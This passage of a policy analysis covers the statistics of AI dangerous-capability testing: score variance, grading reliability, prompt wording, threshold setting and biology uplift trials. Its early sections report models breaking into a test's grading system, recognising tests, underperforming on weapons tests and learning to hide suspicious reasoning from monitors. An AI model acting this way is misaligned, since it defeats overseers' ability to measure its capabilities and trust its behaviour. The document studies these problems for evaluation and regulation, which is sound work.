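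METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. The conclusion may well be right, but it no longer rested mainly on METR's own measurement.

Counting cheating as failure in a cyber test can hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Breaking the rules of a software exercise is little evidence of programming skill, but a real intruder would not be bound by such rules. If a model gets its answer by breaking into the system that marks the test, the evaluator should record both the invalid answer and the break-in.

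### The developer's incentive and the Volkswagen case

All of these effects can occur in a test run by an honest developer. A developer that stands to lose money from a high score might also exploit them, or avoid looking closely for them.

Volkswagen did something similar with cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The laboratory results were repeatable and the legal limit was exact, but the test was useful only if cars behaved the same way on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable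 equipment.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it. Li and colleagues cite research in which training meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model also led it to reason about the test. A model's awareness of being tested is therefore poor evidence that its developer committed fraud. Under SB 53, a developer that deliberately trained a model to fail a weapons test and then published the low score as evidence of safety could face a claim that it made a misleading statement. A developer whose model underperformed by accident might be able to rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

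Investigators could check Volkswagen's emissions tests by driving the cars and measuring their exhaust, but no one can safely measure how much an AI model helps real attackers. Volkswagen's software also always made the cars look cleaner than they were, while Hsu and Arnesen's models looked less safe in the test than they were in use.

A developer can also accidentally destroy evidence of these effects. If it trains a model not to write suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the reasoning and keep the behaviour. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding such training. It also said it could become more worried about future models if they showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

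Outside evaluators reduce the developer's control over the results but may still depend on its permission. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood their review to be limited to confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. However, it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organisation Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff would work inside OpenAI to examine how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception and other misbehaviour. The trial does not cover dangerous-capability tests.

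## How much scores move with wording and repetition

Even when a test is fair and the model isn't deliberately underperforming, its score can change from one run to the next. The model may word its answers differently, the servers may process its requests differently, the tester may rephrase the task, or a new grader may mark the same answer differently. Using another set of equally suitable questions would also change the score. These differences matter most near a cut-off. A model that scores 49% on Monday and 51% on Tuesday would fall on different sides of a 50% cut-off.

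### Running the same test again

A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each one partly at random. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

In practice, repeated runs of the same test often don't give identical results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, attributes some of this variation to the way providers process many requests in one batch. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when hosted by different companies, for example because one company stores the model's parameters less precisely to save computing. An evaluator who rents the model from one host may therefore test a weaker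 version than customers can get from another.

A small difference early in an agent's task can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. According to calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

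Scores on smaller tests vary more between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, changed between success and failure. The tasks came from 50 software projects, about 20 from each. With another model, the score on one project fell from 60% to 25% between runs. Many dangerous-capability tests have about 20 tasks or fewer.

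Other models' results vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a model named as Astra, run at low effort, attempted each of 50 computer-use tasks five times. It completed 42 of them every time and six of them never, so it averaged 87.2% and solved 88.0% of the tasks at least once. By contrast, the software agent in *SWE-Doctor* (2026) averaged 54.0% but solved 70.0% of its tasks at least once in five runs. Repetition matters most for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are also the most useful for judging whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

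Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to get a stable score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time at its normal setting. At temperature 0 it will nearly always give the wrong answer, because that answer is more probable. The result looks stable, but it doesn't show that a user at the normal setting would get the correct answer in two attempts out of five.

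### Calculating the uncertainty

A standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from the value that a much larger test would give. If each answer is right or wrong and all the answers are independent, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that scores 45% on 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from about 31% to 59%.

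Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, because an easy task stays easy. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a large pool of similar ones, which splits the variance of the score into two parts:

variance of the score = between-task variance / number of tasks + within-task variance / total number of runs

Between-task variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from one task to another, and within-task variance measures how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

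Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks 10 times each and succeeds in 45% of the 500 runs, with a between-task variance of 0.12 and a within-task variance of 0.1275. The variance of the score is 0.12/50 + 0.1275/500 = 0.002655, so the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points. A tester who treats the 500 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of only 2.2 points.

The mistake matters if a framework's cut-off is 50%. A standard error of 2.2 points gives an interval of about 41% to 49%, so the model seems to be safely below the cut-off. The correct interval is about 35% to 55%, which includes the cut-off.

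The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same two variances.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running the same 50 tasks ten times as often would hardly improve the estimate, while using 500 different tasks would more than halve the error. New tasks are expensive when experts have to write them, so a developer may find it easier to pay for more runs.

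The right standard error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example above, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is only 1.6 points, because it excludes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The larger standard error, for generalized accuracy, is the relevant one for a legal duty about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker won't be limited to the 50 tasks in the test.

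Even that figure assumes that the tasks are independent. A test of weapons knowledge might ask ten questions about each of five scenarios, and a model that misunderstands a scenario may get all ten wrong. When Miller allowed for this kind of grouping in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. No statistical formula can correct for a pool of tasks that omits part of the hazard, which is a problem of content evidence.

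### Comparing two models

When two models take separate tests, the difference between their scores is more uncertain than either score. If each score has a standard error of 5.2 points, the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the correlation between the two models' question scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 5.2 points.

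Statistical noise affects the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models, which allows the new model's benchmark scores only a negligible margin of error. For a model that scores about 60%, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 points either way with 500 independent questions and 13.6 points with 50. If signatories could ignore any difference within that margin, the noisiest benchmark would give them the most freedom. The word "negligible" supports a stricter reading, in which the margin itself must be small. Under that reading, a benchmark of 50 questions would usually be too short to justify the exemption.

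Long tasks give especially little data. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A second model that succeeds in 6 of 10 has twice the observed success rate, but a split at least this uneven would occur in about 37% of such comparisons even if the two models were equally able (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, the tester would need more than 40 attempts by each model.

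A high p-value does not show that the models are equally capable, so a developer could not use it to argue that the second model is no more dangerous. Three genuine successes show that a model can complete the attack, however wide the interval around its success rate is.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. If a model fails all 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 31%. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail 10 times in a row about 11% of the time, and would then be wrongly judged incapable. These intervals also cover only one simulated network, so they don't show how the model would do on others.

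### Disagreement between graders

Repeating a test does not remove grading errors. Suppose a model answers 45% of questions correctly, but the grader rejects 20% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The expected score is 38.75%, however many times the model takes the test.

The simplest graders are programs that search a reply for the expected words. If the right answer is "carbon dioxide", such a program would accept "oxygen, not carbon dioxide". Caban points out that a fixed rule like this always gives the same reply the same grade, so it can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong.

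To find out how well a grader works, testers can compare its marks with a person's on the same answers. The formula for Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a program each mark 10 of 100 answers as correct, with only three in common. They agree on 86 of the 100 answers. But two graders who each accepted 10% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them on average, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Dangerous-capability tests often have few correct answers, so raw agreement can make a grader look much better than it is.

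Caban cites a preprint that compared several automated graders with two human graders. Keyword search had a kappa of 0.049, hardly better than chance. A single AI judge reached 0.567, and a panel of three AI judges did worse, at 0.432. The two human graders had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. These figures come from one benchmark, and newer judges may do better, but they show that adding judges does not guarantee better grading.

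An AI judge's marks can also depend on the order in which it reads the answers. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) modelled each verdict as depending on earlier verdicts in the same batch. The fitted models' 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of 36 measured patterns in 100 new batches. The paper studies shuffling the order and averaging the results as a remedy.

Human experts can disagree too. In another preprint that Caban cites, three psychiatrists rated AI models' replies about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several graders and ordered scales. The rating criteria were probably at fault because they left too much undefined. A red-teaming score could have the same weakness if it depends on one expert's view of how useful an answer is to a weapon-maker, and having a second expert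 grade the same answers would reveal it.

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for any scoring that decides deployment or supports regulatory reporting. None of the automated graders in the first preprint reached a kappa close to 0.80. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

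Caban also argues that the weaknesses of an agent test multiply. If V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ the realism of any simulated users and V₃ the quality of the grading, the whole test's validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It should not be used as a formula for discounting a score, because a kappa of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of a score is valid, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. Caban could not calculate the product for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. Three of the four benchmarks use a fixed rule with no second grader, and nobody has published the comparison needed for the fourth.

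Marking may distort a score even if it adds little to the variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one test five times and attributed 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent finished the task, and less to the judges' marks. A judge that is too strict in every run would lower the score without adding to that variance.

### Changing the wording

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and separators, could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Kearns cites later studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted scores.

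Models have improved greatly since 2023, but rewording an instruction can still change their results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped well with real faults, such as a tool that timed out, but could fail when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers call their findings preliminary in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. They quote the draft's warning that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, although changing the format may shift scores randomly or systematically.

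The two-part formula above assumes one fixed wording, so it leaves out the variation between wordings. Suppose a tester writes four reasonable versions of the instructions and the model scores 38%, 44%, 47% and 51% on the same 50 tasks, with 10 runs of each task per version. The average is 45%, and the standard deviation between versions is about 5.5 points. If the tester had used only one version, picked at random, the standard error including wording would be about 7.3 points. Averaging all four reduces it to about 5.6.

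### The average prompt and the best prompt

If the cut-off in this example is 50%, the model's average score is below it but its best score reaches it. Both figures can be correct, because the average measures typical performance and the best score measures the highest performance observed.

The average score across prompts estimates what people get with ordinary wording, so it suits claims about how often a model gives harmful help in normal use. The score from the best prompt estimates what someone can get by searching for a good wording, so it suits claims about what the model can do for a determined attacker. The EU Code's requirement to match the elicitation ability of misuse actors supports using the best prompt's score, at least where those actors could find that prompt. Even a novice might copy a good prompt posted online.

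Under SB 53, whether a score triggers a duty may depend on the developer's own framework. If the framework promises safeguards for a model that "scores above 50%" and does not mention wording, the developer could point to the average of 45%, while the state could point to the best result of 51%. If a developer knew that one wording produced much higher scores but published only the average as evidence that its model lacked an ability, it might also have to defend that statement as not misleading.

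Comparing models fairly requires using the same procedure for each. NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts to each model to measure its full ability. If a developer tried 40 wordings on the reference model and one on the new model, the comparison would be biased towards finding the new model no more capable.

The best prompt's score tends to be too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If 10 wordings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points from variation between runs, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The remedy is again to score the chosen wording on separate tasks.

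NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of items usually matters more. In a 50-task test, this split would leave 10 to 15 tasks for the final score, and the standard error would be 9 to 12 points with the variances in the earlier example. A small test may therefore have too few tasks both to find the best prompt and to measure its effect precisely.

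### What a compliance report should disclose

A regulator cannot recalculate the uncertainty from a single percentage. To judge whether a result near a cut-off means anything, it would need at least the following from the developer:

- The number of tasks, how the developer chose them, which ones are related, and the number of runs per task.
- The result of every run on every task, so that the regulator can separate between-task from within-task variance.
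- The exact model version, the host, the safeguards in place, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.
- Every wording the developer tried, its score, and whether the reported score comes from the average, the best or a wording chosen in advance on separate tasks.
- The grading method, with its agreement with human graders on a representative sample, corrected for chance.
- The standard error or confidence interval, with a statement of which sources of variation it includes.
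- Any runs the developer excluded, and why.

Much of this already appears in NAAIMES's voluntary guidance, which also recommends keeping full records of the model's answers and of any AI judge's marking. Requiring repeated trials is not unusual. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, requires at least five public trials per task.

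Developers have a good reason not to publish the questions in a weapons test, since the questions could help an attacker or leak into training data. But a table of successes and failures that identifies each question only by number avoids both risks and is enough to calculate the standard error. The regulator could inspect the questions and the marking in private.

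## Setting the cut-off score and what follows on each side of it

A confidence interval helps a regulator judge whether a model's true score is above or below the cut-off, but someone still has to decide where to set the cut-off. Developers write capability thresholds in words, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon, and these have to be translated into a score. Examiners in educational testing likewise have to choose a score to represent the level of competence they have in mind.

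Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching module for test designers, quotes a critic who in 1978 called setting such standards "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". Cizek accepts that setting a passing score takes judgement, and compares this to due process in law. Although nobody can discover a "true" passing score, people can set one by following a rational procedure, applying it consistently and explaining it.

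### Turning words into a number

One way to set the cut-off is to give the test to people. The Frontier Model Forum calls expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If novices using a model do well below expert level on key technical tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that the model has not removed the bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk.

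*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives an example with a lower cut-off of 60%, which is what science undergraduates score on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because choosing among listed answers is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of the ability, so the model should be tested further. Under the standard, developers should also report whether they set these ranges before running the test, since a developer that already knows the score can choose a cut-off just above it.

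A model that scores no higher than a novice could still help that novice if the two know different things. Suppose a novice and a model each answer 60% of the questions correctly and make independent mistakes. If the novice always recognises the better answer, they would get 84% right together.

Experts can also set a cut-off by judging the questions. In the Angoff method, the most widely used procedure of this kind, each judge imagines a barely competent person and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The average estimate becomes the passing score. In Cizek's example, 13 judges rated 10 questions twice. Their passing scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second. The final average was 73.8%, which Cizek rounds up to 8 questions out of 10.

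For a weapons test, the judges would imagine a minimally dangerous model, one only just able to help a novice succeed. They would also have reason to round the cut-off score down. Rounding up keeps incompetent people from getting a licence, but in a weapons test it would put a model with 7 correct answers below the cut-off.

A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form and keep a clear picture of a borderline student. According to Cizek, researchers had done little to test that criticism by 1996. The criticism is a greater worry for AI because nobody has knowingly worked with a borderline dangerous model, the way teachers have worked with many borderline students.

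Another method, contrasting groups, uses real people instead of imaginary performers. Judges sort them into competent and incompetent groups, and the designers choose the score that best separates the two. Evaluators can't yet do this with models because they have no agreed set of dangerous ones. The Forum suggests finding which scores on simpler tests go with success in realistic simulations.

Risk modelling sets a cut-off by starting from the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a company or regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable, model the routes to harm, and find the capability at which the risk becomes too high. Other industries already use numerical risk limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

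Suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone uses a model to carry out a catastrophic attack. If five groups try each year, and 1 in 100 of those that finish the technical work go on to cause a catastrophe, the model can raise each group's chance of finishing that work by at most 0.2 percentage points without exceeding the accepted risk. No affordable human uplift study could detect an effect that small. If only one group tries every two years, the limit is 2 percentage points.

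Koessler and colleagues recommend using estimates of AI risk to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. They also warn that a numerical risk limit may tempt companies to produce low estimates.

Finally, a cut-off can be a convention, such as 50%. A convention is easy to apply, and everyone knows it in advance. These are advantages in law, but they give no reason to think that a model scoring 49% is safe. A convention is easier to defend when a score that reaches it leads only to closer examination.

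Whatever the method, Cizek treats a panel's cut-off score as a recommendation that the body with authority over the decision must review. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, the developer can act as both the panel and the reviewing body. Cizek credits Richard Jaeger with an alternative, which is to consult every group with a legitimate interest in the outcome and use the lowest of the groups' median scores. For a weapons test, the most cautious group would then set the cut-off.

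### The safety margin

If the trigger were set exactly at the estimated danger point, random error would push the scores of about half the models that had just reached that point below the trigger. A safety margin lowers the trigger to allow for this error.

Suppose a panel puts the danger point at 60%, with a standard error of 3 points, and a model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points. The combined standard error is √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6 points. To catch about 95% of models at the danger point, the trigger has to be about 10 points lower (1.645 × 6), at 50%. If evaluators expect better tools to raise the model's score by 6 points after release, they should subtract those points too, which puts the trigger at 44%.

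With a calculation like this, the AI Office could challenge each component of a signatory's margin, and signatories would have a reason to improve their tests, since a more precise test needs a smaller margin. The Forum mentions another way to allow for later improvements, which is to treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

### How much a pass lowers the risk

The chance that a passing model is dangerous depends on how many such models have the capability and how often the test catches them. Suppose 20 of every 100 models like the one under test have it, and the test flags 70% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. It will then pass 6 dangerous models and 72 safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing model is dangerous:

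(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%

If poor elicitation means that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, 12 of them pass along with the 72 safe ones, and the chance rises to 14.3%. Changing the test's difficulty or the cut-off has different effects on passes and flags:

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models cleared | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
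|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90% | 7.7% | 64% |
| Poor elicitation | 40% | 90% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Very easy, or low cut-off | 99% | 30% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Very hard, or high cut-off | 40% | 99% | 13.2% | 91% |

A low score on a very easy test, like the elementary biology quiz, is the strongest evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while a high score on a very hard test is the strongest evidence that it has one.

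The chance that a passing model is dangerous also depends on what proportion of such models have the capability. If half do, that chance is 25% after a pass on the original test. The same test therefore gives less reassurance as models improve and more of them have the capability. Nobody knows the true rates for any real weapons test, but a developer that relies on a pass can state the rates it is assuming.

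Whether 7.7% is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Putting safeguards on all 78 passing models would burden 72 safe models to cover 6 dangerous ones, or 12 safe models for each dangerous one. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile when a false pass does more than 12 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe model. Among models that pass the poorly elicited test, the ratio of safe to dangerous is only 6 to 1. The harm assigned to a false pass has to reflect the chance that someone actually uses the model to cause it.

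### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with that success rate would fail all 10 attempts about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The 31% upper limit given earlier for the same result is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

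At a 26% success rate, an attacker who tried 10 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. These figures assume that the attacker is no more likely than the tester to succeed on each attempt.

### Showing that two models are similar

Sampling error also makes it hard to prove that a model qualifies for the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption. Suppose a new model scores 47% on 200 questions and the reference model scores 45%. If the analyst treats the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −8 to +12 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to conclude that it is negligible.

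Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person claiming similarity. The analyst first chooses the largest increase that would be negligible, say 3 points, and claims similarity only if the data rule out a larger one. Only an increase matters here, so the analyst can use a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 2 + 1.645 × 5, or about 10 points. That is above 3 points, so the analyst can't claim that the new model is similar.

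Comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends, makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the new model correctly answers 14 questions that the reference model gets wrong, the reference model correctly answers 10 that the new one gets wrong, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 176. The standard error of the difference is then about √24 / 200, or 2.4 points, and the upper limit falls to 6 points, which is still too high to rule out a 3-point increase. If the two models were equally able and disagreed on 12% of questions, a developer would need about 820 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out that increase. Without the question-by-question comparison, it would need about 3,400.

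The European Commission text doesn't specify a statistical test or a figure for a "negligible" margin. But it requires signatories to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes it hard to argue that uncertain scores count as equal. On a strict reading, the new model in the unpaired example would have to score about 8 points below the reference model.

That reading would deny the exemption to many models that deserve it. With five independent benchmarks, a new model exactly as capable as the reference model would have less than a 5% chance of scoring no higher on all of them, even without a safety margin. Larger benchmarks and paired comparisons would reduce this problem without loosening the standard. If a reference model later loses its status, the Code gives the signatory six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped.

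### Acting on proof or acting on doubt

Under a rule-in design, the developer must act when evidence shows that the model has the capability, while under a rule-out design, it must act unless evidence excludes the capability. When the evidence is unclear, the developer therefore has to act only under the rule-out design.

If a model scores 45%, with an interval of 35% to 55%, and the cut-off is 50%, the rule-in design requires nothing and the rule-out design requires safeguards. If a larger test narrowed the interval to between 41% and 49%, neither design would require safeguards. A rule-out design therefore gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, while a rule-in design favours developers whose tests are too small to give a clear result.

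The EU Code has elements of both a rule that applies when evidence shows a dangerous capability and one that applies when evidence fails to exclude it. Measure 4.1 refers to tiers that a model has "reached", without specifying which of these counts as reaching a tier. But a signatory may proceed only after it determines that the risks are acceptable, so uncertainty about the overall risk should count against release. The recitals also accept a method below the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

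OpenAI has used a rule-out approach for some of its classifications. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks with software tools, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this as precautionary, because the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). The *GPT-5 system card* gives the same reason for classifying that model's reasoning version as High.

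OpenAI again acted while uncertain with Astra in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary.

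By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had the capability. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, the stricter controls would have come more than three weeks later.

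These classifications don't show that a rule-out approach would survive commercial pressure, because OpenAI made them under a framework that it can rewrite. They also make the label "High" ambiguous, since it may mean that a model has the capability or only that OpenAI could not rule it out. Readers need to know which finding the company made.

### One-way triggers

Under a one-way trigger, a score at or above the cut-off adds duties, but a lower score does not remove any. Another criterion, such as training compute, has to determine which developers owe the basic duties.

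A one-way trigger, under which a high score adds duties but a low score doesn't remove the basic ones, fits the evidence because a model's success on a test shows more about its capabilities than a failure does. It also reduces the reward for weak testing, which can let a developer escape safeguards under an ordinary trigger. Bad testing can still hide a reason for extra duties, but the basic duties apply whatever the score.

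The main objection is that if passing an evaluation lifts no duties, developers of harmless models must keep paying to meet the basic ones, and hundreds of models may soon exceed the EU's compute threshold. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections may wrongly slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

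One-way triggers can also discourage testing, because a test can add to a developer's duties but never reduce them. The law would therefore have to require the test and set minimum standards for it.

Regulators could limit these costs by keeping the basic duties light, such as testing, reporting and monitoring, and requiring expensive safeguards only for models that reach the cut-off. A low cut-off could then lead first to more testing, which costs less than delaying a release. The Forum similarly argues that further assessment should err towards including too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

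A strict one-way rule also discards good evidence. For example, a score below the cut-off on the very easy test in the table lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 0.8%. A law could let such a score reduce some duties for a limited time, provided the developer can justify the claim that the test catches nearly every dangerous model.

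## Comparing biological scores with laboratory outcomes

A developer would need criterion evidence, which compares scores with a real outcome, to show that a biology test catches nearly every dangerous model. The closest safe outcome is success in legitimate laboratory work, which researchers can measure in human uplift studies.

### How models and experts score

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, consists of questions about problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. In 2025 the test's designers, Götting and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

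Models have since improved. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models scored about 52% by July 2026, compared with an expert baseline of about 22%.

The scoring rule makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. A test-taker who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions fully right, and one who judges 90% correctly will get about 53%.

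Experts' scores also depend on how the test makes them work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a set of biology tasks that a model can largely do by writing code. Models matched or exceeded many of the human participants, who had biology PhDs and at least two years of programming experience. But experts would normally do some of these tasks with specialised software or by hand, so the test may have understated their ability, just as poor elicitation can understate a model's.

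Scoring below experts on biological benchmarks used to be helpful evidence that a model was safe. In an essay published by METR (2026), a member of a laboratory trial's research team points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the risk.

### Help with written work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds each usually did one coding task. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%.

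Across all the tasks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

Novices with models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. A regulator who used the model's score to estimate how well a novice could do with it would have greatly overestimated the novice's performance, even on a written test.

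The UK's AISI also found a large effect on written work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did. CSIS stresses that the study measured whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could produce anything.

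### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to the laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first had four hours of training in using models.

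Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was completing all three tasks in the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the standard for success on one task. The Frontier Model Forum, one of two funders, had a seat on the advisory board and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

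| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
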